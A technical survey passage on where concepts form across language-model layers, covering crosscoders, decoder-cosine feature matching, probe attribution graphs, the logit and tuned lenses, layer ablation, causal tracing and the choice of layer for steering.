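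To reduce this second problem, Lawson and colleagues repeated the experiment after using the tuned lens to make the layers' activations more alike. Features were then active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained. A shift in direction common to all features is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the tuned lens may not correct for changes specific to one feature.

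A more direct check would be to project the stream onto a feature's direction at the layers where the feature is off. If the projection stays high, the feature is off only because other features were stronger. Until someone does this, the layers where such a feature is active are better evidence of where the concept is prominent in the stream than of where it is present.

### Features that change direction

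Crosscoders give different results, partly because they make the opposite assumption. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features were strongest at one layer. Some faded quickly on either side, but many faded gradually and were substantial across most of the model. Feature directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even where the feature remained strong.

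A crosscoder cannot, by construction, reproduce Lawson and colleagues' main result, because it gives each feature one activation per token and fixes the feature's relative strength at each layer for all tokens. The shared autoencoder lets a feature's active layers vary from token to token but fixes its direction across layers. Neither method would fit a concept well if its direction changes across layers and it also arrives at different depths on different tokens.

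The gradual profiles do not prove that a concept forms gradually. Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could create a feature and the next could amplify it. The ordinary crosscoder also reads all layers at once, so later layers affect whether a feature is active. An early decoder direction might then reflect only words that tend to occur with the concept. The "weakly causal" variant is better for finding an onset, because each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones.

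They also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, with encoders that could read only the stream before the MLP. The features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, those found only in its output, and those found in both. The features found only in the output are good candidates for features the MLP newly computes. One of them responded to words such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for the individual words. Features found in both places often had quite different directions in each, which suggests that MLPs pass on many features in a new direction. This would explain some of the drift in the residual stream, and it would mean that cosine similarity between decoder directions misses inherited features.

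Crosscoders can also describe activations across layers with far fewer features. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of two features that are each present at five layers and combine into another feature present at the last three. Separate autoencoders would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. In their experiments, the crosscoder fitted the activations much better than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss when the computing budget was large. They describe all these results as preliminary.

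### Where decoder cosine fails

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how much decoder cosine misses. They looked for combinations of three features: one in the stream before a layer, one in the layer's MLP output and a target in the stream afterwards. They removed the MLP feature's contribution where the first two were active together, and measured the change in the target. They called an effect strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

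| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 262,735 | the 30,000 ranked highest |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects where both cosines with the target are below .7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects where both are below .4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

In Pythia, following only cosines of .7 or more would have missed 88% of the strong effects, so a low cosine is poor evidence that there is no link. A high cosine is fairly good evidence of a link, since 70% of combinations where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least .7 showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all combinations.

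The 88% figure counts combinations of features, so it does not mean that cosine gives the wrong origin for 88% of features. The same MLP feature and target can appear in many combinations, each with a different feature from the earlier stream. A feature can also have many influences, whereas Laptev and colleagues look only for its closest match. The Gemma result is less damaging to the cosine method, but it covers only the combinations that already looked most promising, so it can't show how many effects the method misses in that model.

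These ablations also removed only the MLP's part, so they do not prove that the target depends on the combination. In a separate test on 4,096 highly ranked pairs, Droste and colleagues removed the feature from the earlier stream instead, and the MLP feature changed strongly in 91.9% of the pairs. This supports their view that the MLP often uses what is already in the stream to compute a feature with a different direction. Comparing directions would not reveal the causal link between the two features.

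### Training features to predict their successors

Instead of matching features after training, one can train the autoencoders so that matches are easier to find. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, begin at the last layer and work backwards. At each layer, an encoder selects 32 features, and a decoder uses them to predict the next layer's activation. The next layer's encoder, which no longer changes, converts this prediction into features. The loss is the squared difference between these features and the ones it finds in the real activation:

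loss = ‖ẑ(l+1) − z(l+1)‖²

They compared the method with seven others on eight models, the largest of which has about two billion parameters. One measure was the share of a feature's total link strength that goes to its five strongest successors. Another was how well the strengths of all features at one layer, before selection, predict those at the next. Here are some of the results for GPT-2 Large:

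| Method | Share of the five strongest links | Prediction of the next layer (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | .231 | .313 |
| Transcoders | .295 | .361 |
| Crosscoder | .374 | .424 |
| Same encoder at every layer | .207 | .286 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | .545 | .600 |

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a step's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Using the same encoder at every layer did worse than training separate autoencoders, so giving features the same index across layers is not enough to make them correspond.

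Kaneko and colleagues then followed individual features in GPT-2 Large. One that responded to phrases such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17, and the strongest successor received .31, .29 and .27 of its link strength in turn. A feature for speech split into one for the content and one for the attribution. A feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

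The method does well on these measures partly because its training rewards nearly the same thing, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge. Concentrated links can also be misleading. In one of their controls, a direct map from one layer's features to the next, without the step through the model's activations, put .766 of the strength on five links. But its R² was only .309, no better than assuming that the stream doesn't change between layers (.323).

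A more independent check compared the meanings of linked features. For each method, one language model described 50 features from layer 17 and their strongest successors, and another judged whether the two descriptions in each pair referred to the same concept. It judged that they did in 72% of pairs for the sparse-to-sparse method and 48% for autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output. This is only modest evidence that the sparse-to-sparse links are more meaningful, because the check covered just 50 features per method and used no human judges.

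The training objective favors features that help predict the next layer, so it probably captures fewer of those that are about to disappear. This preference for continuity helps in following a feature once it exists, but it is a drawback when looking for where a concept emerges, because it can skew the count of new features.

### What makes a probe fire

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* proposes *concept-targeted attribution*, which traces a probe's score back to sparse features at earlier layers. These features can also help identify which earlier computations produce the score.

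Concept-targeted attribution builds on attribution graphs, which researchers usually use to explain why a model predicts a particular token. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that persists does not need a new copy at each layer. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for the prompt. Influence then passes through the model linearly, and researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to a chosen number. This number is normally a token's score before the softmax, but concept-targeted attribution uses the probe's score instead. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show which features raised the probe's score, but not why attention moved information where it did.

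The researchers applied this to toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using a difference-of-means probe at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma, two features from the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal and largely predicted the probe's score at every layer. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The training data paired toxic sentences with polite rewrites that kept the topic but changed the wording, so the probe could rely on offensive words.

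Truthfulness had no comparable early signal. Its most informative features were mostly around layer 9. One of the strongest responded to place names, probably because some of the training statements were about which country a city is in. This is a reason to test the probe on other kinds of facts.

### The belief point and the growing stream

The researchers built each graph at the concept's "belief point", the layer where the average probe score of positive examples rises most from the previous layer, provided that the probe's accuracy there is close to its peak. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, the belief points were layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity. Like Kunz and Kuhlmann's gain, this rule is meant to find the layer that builds a concept rather than later ones that only carry it forward.

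But the score is a raw dot product between the activation and a direction of length 1, so it also depends on the activation's length. If an activation has a cosine of 0.2 with the probe's direction at four successive layers, and its lengths there are 100, 120, 150 and 250, the scores are 20, 24, 30 and 50. The score rises most at the last step, although the activation's alignment with the concept hasn't changed.

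This is a realistic concern because residual stream vectors grow longer with depth, as Lawson and colleagues confirmed. The scores also vary greatly in scale. At the belief points for toxicity, the average score before ablation was 102.5 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama, although the probes were about equally accurate (90.0% and 90.9%).

Growth in the stream could therefore account for some of the late belief points, especially those for toxicity and sentiment. Probes could already detect toxicity in early layers, and the most informative features came from the first layer, which is further evidence against treating its belief point as an onset layer. The rise at layer 22 may reflect amplification of a signal already present in much earlier layers. Steady growth is a less likely explanation for the belief points in the middle of Gemma, because it would tend to produce the largest rises near the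 end.

Dividing each score by the length of the activation would remove this effect. Subtracting the average score of the negative examples would also help, since a shift common to both classes raises the positive score without making the classes easier to separate. Henry's separation measure could be used instead, and it avoids both problems.

The rule can also select a layer where the probe barely detects the concept. In Llama-3.2-1B, the belief point for truthfulness was layer 1, where the probe's accuracy was 55.2%.

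### Removing what the probe reads

For each prompt, the researchers built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They then ablated the features found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the token's graph, or those found in both. A token counts as changed if the model's most likely next token is different after the ablation. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

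| Features removed | Toxicity score, layer 22 | Tokens changed | Truthfulness score, layer 14 | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by 60% without changing any next tokens, while removing the output-only features changed every next token but barely affected the score. This is good evidence that the model can represent toxicity through features that have little influence on its next token. A monitor based only on the predicted token would miss this information.

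These features may still influence behaviour. The next word after a toxic sentence may have little to do with toxicity, and the experiment did not test whether the model would refuse a request or change its tone several words later. It also did not count changes in probability that left the most likely token unchanged. Part of the separation also comes from how the researchers selected the features, since they chose ones that contributed to one target and not the other.

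The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% but changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the features in both graphs lowered the score by 93% and changed two thirds of the tokens. The model therefore seems to use many of the same features to represent whether a statement is true and to predict the next token, which makes it harder to alter one without affecting the other.

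## Intermediate predictions and the division of work across depth

An attribution graph for the next token works backwards from the model's final scores. One can also apply the model's output step to an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if processing stopped there. Doing this at each layer shows how an answer develops with depth, and it needs no labelled texts. But a concept can be in the residual stream without favouring any token, and some early predictions may be artefacts of the method. Researchers have also compared layers by removing them or changing their order. Both kinds of experiment are relevant to whether complex concepts have to form in later layers.

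### The logit lens

A model normally applies its final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U only after the last layer. The logit lens applies them to the stream after layer l:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a four-layer model has to continue "She is not afraid of the", its stream has three numbers, and its vocabulary contains only "dark" and "dog". The output direction for "dark" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "dog" is (0, 1, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the first number in the stream is then the score for "dark" and the second is the score for "dog":

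| After layer | Stream at the last token | Probability of "dark" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 2) | .27 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 3) | .50 |
| 3 | (2, 1, 3) | .73 |
| 4 | (4, 1, 3) | .95 |

The lens gives "dog" at layer 1, a tie at layer 2 and "dark" from layer 3 on.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives examples from a model with layers 0 to 11. After "Abraham", the top prediction is "Lincoln" from layer 0. In another text, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 10, and in one about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at layer 11. The difference probably has more to do with how strongly the preceding words suggest the answer than with the complexity of the concept, since a second is not a more complex concept than Abraham Lincoln.

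### Concepts that favour no word

In the invented example, the third number stands for fear. It is already 2 after layer 1, but neither word's direction includes it, so the logit lens can't show it. Later layers could still use it to raise the score for "dark". *PatchLens* (2026) points out that in real models, too, information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found evidence that models represent a word's meaning well before the logit lens shows a confident prediction. They trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked in the middle of the models. Up to that point, the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens.

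Some concepts don't correspond to a single token. Curth and colleagues studied family relations and had to leave out in-laws, because "mother-in-law" takes several tokens in most models. Hidden resentment is even harder to detect with the logit lens, because no particular next word would reveal it. One could add up the probabilities of related words such as "angry" and "bitter", but these may be high only because the text is about to mention anger. The logit lens is most useful when the concept is itself the answer the model has to produce.

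### Correcting for a different coordinate system

The logit lens sometimes fails even when the residual stream contains the right information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In two other models, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

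One reason is the change of directions with depth described earlier. Suppose layer 1 in the example kept the score for "dark" in the second number and the score for "dog" in the first. The lens would mix up the two words, although nothing was missing. The tuned lens tries to correct for this by learning a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l) for each layer, together called a translator:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

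The matrix can rotate or stretch the stream, and the vector can shift it. A matrix that swaps the first two numbers would solve the problem in the example. Training adjusts the translator to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the actual next word, training doesn't push the translator to learn facts that the model hasn't learned.

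Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lenses favour certain tokens overall. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias.

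*Darkness Visible* measured how often each lens's top prediction was the correct next token, over 204,800 tokens:

| | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.7% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 29.5% | 39.0% |
| Tuned lens | 3.5% | 9.0% | 11.7% | 19.0% | 34.9% | 39.0% |

The correction triples accuracy at layer 0 to 9%, so some of the logit lens's failure there comes from a difference in coordinates. But 9% is still far below 39%. Most of the information behind the model's final prediction is either missing at layer 0 or present in a form that a linear translator can't use.

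Accuracy at a single layer also doesn't show when a correct prediction is later reversed. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some layer in 47% of cases, compared with 39% at the final layer, so in at least 8% of cases the correct token ranked first and was later displaced.

A translator can do more than change coordinates. In the example, it could learn to add the third number to the first, because text expressing fear of something unnamed often continues with "dark". The stream after layer 1 would become (2, 1, 2), and the probability of "dark" would be .73, although the logit lens doesn't favour "dark" until layer 3. The tuned lens shows what can be predicted from a layer, which may include results that the model itself computes only in later layers. This makes it better for detecting information early. Curth and colleagues wanted to know how close the stream was to a state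 that already gives the answer, so they chose the logit lens, which is better for finding when the answer takes its final form.

### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models the beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded the top prediction at every layer. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions.

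About 80% of the early predictions of common tokens had changed by the last layer, as had nearly all early predictions of rare ones. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". A common word is the safest guess without context, and later layers replace it as attention brings in more of the text.

The lens itself may be producing these guesses. The plain logit lens gives the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to poor decoding, since rare tokens are by far the largest group and most errors will land on one of them. But the tuned lens may also be biased, toward common tokens. If a layer contained no information about the next token, a well-trained translator would reproduce the model's average prediction, with a common word on top.

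Gupta and colleagues show that the average probability the tuned lens gives each token is close to the average at the final layer. The lens therefore doesn't overestimate the probability of common tokens overall, but a lens that always gave the average prediction would also pass this test. Gupta and colleagues also point out that common tokens dominate only in early layers, although the translators for all layers have the same training objective. This doesn't rule out the translators as the cause, because a translator would give the average prediction mainly where information is scarce.

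Their third test is more convincing. They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. This suggests that the bias towards "the" is in the stream itself, though training the lens to raise the probability of similar words such as "a" may have raised that of "the" too.

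A simple further test would be to apply the lens to the average activation of an early layer, which contains nothing specific to any one text. If the top prediction were still "the", the early predictions might mostly reflect the lens's default output. For now, they are good evidence that early layers contain little information about the next word, but weaker evidence that the model first predicts "the" and later revises that prediction.

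### How depth varies with the token

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, when the model's final prediction was a word such as "the" or "this", that word first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, this happened closer to layer 20. Part of this gap comes from the early preference for common words. If the lens gives "the" for most texts at layer 1, it will also do so for texts where "the" is the final prediction, whether or not the model has used the context yet.

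Factual answers show a different pattern. For "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the answer "New York City" takes three tokens. For correct three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the average layers at which each token first became the top prediction were:

| Token of the answer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 27 | 20 | 12 |

Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict from those two words alone. The depth therefore reflects how predictable a token is and doesn't show that the model represents cities earlier than New York. The averages for the three positions also come from different numbers of prompts (409, 846 and 924), so differences between the facts may explain some of the gap.

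The first token of a correct answer also appeared at a later layer when the answer had several tokens than when it had only one. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers appeared at layer 15 on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have to anticipate the rest of the answer. When the models answered incorrectly, longer answers did not take more layers than one-token answers, so length alone can't explain the delay.

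On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens's top predictions included the valid options, such as A to D, by about the middle of the model, but the choice among them kept changing in later layers. Gupta and colleagues tested this division without the lens by patching activations from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after a patch in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a late one. This suggests that the residual stream at the answer position had fixed the set of possible answers by the later layers.

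The lens's estimate matched the layer of this change in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, the estimate was several layers too late, because near-misses such as lower-case letters and "neutral" kept some valid options out of the top predictions until then.

### Removing and swapping layers

A lens shows a model's intermediate predictions, but not which layers the model needs to make them. Lad and colleagues removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy, except when the first layer was changed, which made the output useless in every model. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than removing one.

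From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Joining pieces of words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Building features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning improve, while the logit lens remains uncertain |
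| Prediction ensembling (from about the middle) | Turning features into candidate tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% depth |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Removing unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become more common than those that raise them |

In this scheme, a concept such as sentiment would form in the second stage and affect the predicted word in the third. This would explain why probes often succeed well before either lens shows the answer. It also suggests caution about naming a single layer where a concept forms, because if a model works almost as well after two middle layers are swapped, the exact layer can't matter much to its output.

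The stage boundaries are approximate. Lad and colleagues say that one layer may contain several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Model families also differ. Curth and colleagues found that family words dominate the logit lens from around two-thirds of the depth, but earlier in Phi-4 and later in the Qwen2.5 models.

Curth and colleagues also found that, in almost all their models, predictions became less certain in the final layers instead of sharpening, as the last stage would predict, and the probability of family words fell again. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the hardest stories was up to 50% at intermediate layers but only 10% at the end, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. They suspect this is partly because the model expects a different prompt format.

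The geometry of activations provides separate evidence for a distinct middle stage. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) describes work that estimated how many dimensions the activations actually vary along. The estimate was around ten, although each activation had 4,096 numbers. It peaked in the middle layers, and untrained models had no such peak. In those layers, details of wording became harder to recover, while grammar and meaning became easier to recover.

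### What the second half of the model does

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these additions considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the late layers were about as important for the model's output as the early ones, and the late layers seem to improve the prediction largely independently of one another.

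A variant of the experiment skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore works mainly on the current prediction and computes little that later tokens use. At about the same depth, the logit lens output starts to approach the final prediction, and each layer's addition drops sharply in size relative to the residual stream.

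However, whether late layers look dispensable depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several models and found that shallow layers mattered most for retrieving information and for assigning probabilities to given texts. When the models had to reason or write answers, middle and deep layers were essential.

### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

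If a model solves a problem in steps that each need the result of the last, harder problems should involve deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. Like the expected layer in Tenney and colleagues' study of BERT, it is a weighted average of layer numbers, but each layer is weighted by its importance. They measured importance by how much skipping a layer affected the processing of later tokens. If four layers have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2, and reversing the order raises it to 3. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. The study used 20 examples at each level, so it could have missed a small shift.

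Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three definitions of the depth at which a model switches from building features to refining its prediction. These are the results for the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, as fractions of its depth:

| Task | Layers start strengthening what is in the stream | Logit lens is halfway to the final prediction | Top five tokens start to match the final ones |
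|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence completion | .58 | .85 | .96 |
| Primary-school maths | .65 | .85 | .96 |
| Competition maths | .65 | .90 | .96 |

Changing the task moves the switch by at most three layers, but changing the definition moves it by up to 18. The second definition is also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Under that definition, the switch in one 1.5-billion-parameter model fell at 7% of the depth for primary-school maths and at 89% for competition maths. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth, so their better results probably come from writing more steps.

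Curth and colleagues found some contrary evidence. They tested models on stories that describe a chain of family relations. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". They used 100 stories for each chain length, from two relations to ten, and allowed only one-token answers. In four of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, logit lens accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

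The studies may disagree because they measured different things. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss extra work a late layer does for the current token. Curth and colleagues examined that work at the one token where the model has to answer. They also controlled difficulty more precisely, while Hu and colleagues averaged over many answer tokens, some of which were probably easy to predict even in hard problems. However, accuracy on long chains was lower overall, which makes it harder to see where the rise begins and may exaggerate the delay.

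Curth and colleagues used patching to follow a relation word's information through the model. In longer stories, which take more steps, this information generally began to move to other tokens at earlier layers, so the models fit in the additional steps partly by starting sooner.

Training also affects how models use depth. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps. So did GPT-2 and Pythia models after Curth and colleagues retrained all their weights on the family stories, although this retraining impaired their general language ability. A transformer can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary training on text seems to encourage this only weakly.

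These results give little support to the idea that complex concepts must form in later layers. A layer can only use what earlier layers have computed, so the architecture sets a minimum depth for each computation. But a model with many layers can finish a complex computation early, and it may not predict a simple word until the last layer if the context is ambiguous. Some probing studies find complex concepts at greater depth, and this pattern may hold for particular tasks and models, but the difficulty of a problem is a poor guide to the layer where any one concept in it appears.

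## Interventions at different layers

To find where a model uses a particular concept, researchers make a narrow change, such as removing the concept's direction from the residual stream, and repeat it separately at each layer. Skipping a whole layer reveals little about any one concept because it removes everything the layer does. The layer sweep shows how much the change affects the model's output at each layer, and this effect can peak many layers away from where probe accuracy peaks. Layers where the change has no effect are harder to interpret, because later layers may have compensated for it.

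### Three kinds of sweep

In a patching sweep, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", replace the residual stream at some tokens with the stream from a run on "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record the layers where this changes the answer from Paris to Seattle. An ablation sweep removes a concept direction from one layer at a time and measures how much worse the model does. A steering sweep adds a direction, usually one estimated separately for each layer, and measures the change in behaviour.

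| Sweep | What an effect at a layer implies | Why there may be no effect even if the model uses the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The replaced stream holds information that later steps use | Later steps read the information from other tokens |
| Ablation | Later steps use something along the removed direction | Another direction or token holds a copy, or later layers compensate |
| Steering | Later steps respond to the added direction | The push is too weak, too late or in the wrong direction, or later layers cancel it |

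An intervention is rarely effective at only one layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found the effect spread over neighbouring layers, so it steers the five consecutive layers with the highest total effect. The best layer may also differ from prompt to prompt. A standard sweep picks the layer with the highest average effect for each behaviour and uses it for every prompt, while *Where to Steer* (2026) predicts a layer for each prompt.

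### Computing and carrying

Suppose a seven-layer model answers the Space Needle prompt in two steps. Layer 3's MLP looks up the city at the landmark's name, and layer 6's attention copies it to "of", where the model has to answer. Patching from the Space Needle run into the Eiffel Tower run would then give these answers:

| What the researcher replaces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
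| Whole stream at the name, after the layer | Seattle | Seattle | Seattle | Seattle | Seattle | Paris | Paris |
| Whole stream at "of", after the layer | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Seattle | Seattle |
| Only the MLP's output at the name | Paris | Paris | Seattle | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The first row is the same at layers 1, 3 and 5, even though the stream contains only the name at layer 1, layer 3 looks up the city, and layer 5 only passes it along. Replacing a whole stream vector can't distinguish these cases because the vector contains everything the earlier layers wrote, including whatever later layers need to compute the answer. Replacing the vector does show that the move from one token to another happens at layer 6.

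Replacing only what one step adds, as in the third row, singles out layer 3. Sharma and colleagues follow the same logic in bracket-matching models when they compare the stream just before and just after an attention step.

The third row may be less clean in real models. If several layers each add part of the answer, replacing one layer's output may not change the answer. Patching the whole stream also transfers every other difference between the two landmarks, such as their countries and heights. To test one concept, a researcher can replace only the component along its direction, but the result then depends on having found the right direction.

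### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, the best-known layer sweep for facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and tests whether its results are a good guide to where a fact can be changed.

In their Space Needle example, the model first gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run but restores the original activation at one token and layer:

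tracing effect = probability with the activation restored − probability with noise only

If restoring one activation raises the probability to 0.40, the effect is 0.399, or 43% of the 0.922 that the noise removed. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once (five in most of Hase and colleagues' experiments), so a peak at layer 6 may come from a layer next to it.

On average, the effects were largest in early-to-middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues therefore built ROME, a method that edits the weights of one such MLP so that the model completes a factual prompt with a new, false answer. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

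Hase and colleagues measured tracing effects for 652 facts individually instead of averaging over them. Many facts had their largest effects at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing them at layer 6 still worked. Each edit's score was the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

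This result is partly a ceiling effect, because when nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed a task closer to tracing, in which the edit has to recover the correct answer from a noisy name. Tracing results partly predicted success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

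Tracing locates activations that contain enough information to restore the old answer. An edit has to make the model produce a new answer, and it can do so at a layer that had little to do with the old answer, as long as the new information outweighs the old in later layers. The result is therefore strong evidence against using tracing to choose an editing layer, but it doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where the model holds the fact.

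### The best layer to read and the best to steer

Researchers often steer a model at the layer where a probe is most accurate. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on three models that accept text, sound and images. The main one, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, has layers 0 to 27.

They trained probes to recognise five emotions in recordings or images and applied them to text. This worked best at layer 27. They then steered the model towards joy on 30 neutral prompts, adding a vector 12% as long as the stream at each steered layer. A separate emotion classifier estimated how likely the resulting texts were to express joy:

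| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.10 |

Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap, but it compares four steered layers with one. They steered each of the four at full strength, so the model got about four times as much steering. The gap between the two single layers is about sevenfold, and that figure is unreliable because both intervals include zero. They argue that the position of the layers matters more than their number. In absolute terms, however, moving from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13, while going from one layer to four added another 0.40. Steering four late layers at the same strength would have been a fairer comparison.

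Their sweep of all 28 layers, which steered one layer at a time and used 16,800 generated texts, is better evidence. The best layer was 18 for joy (+0.19), 17 for anger (+0.08) and 20 for sadness (+0.04), and the effects were close to zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The last layers of this model do seem to be poor places to steer. For layer 27, the reason may be that no layer comes after it, so the added vector can only shift the scores of the next token directly. When the joy vector is added at layer 18, nine more layers can use it to compute a suitable continuation.

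Still, reading and steering conflict less than the distance between the two peaks suggests. The probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, which is also where steering worked best on average over the three emotions. Using the 95% rule to choose a layer from the probe curve would therefore give the same layer for reading as for steering.

The results for all three models were:

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer | Correlation of the two curves | Joy, steering four layers |
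|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 | +0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 | +0.02 |

Before extending the study to the other two models, Wang and colleagues had decided to count a dissociation if either the correlation between the curves was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models qualified because their peaks were far enough apart. The correlation was at least 0.30 in every model, so the curves do rise and fall together to some extent.

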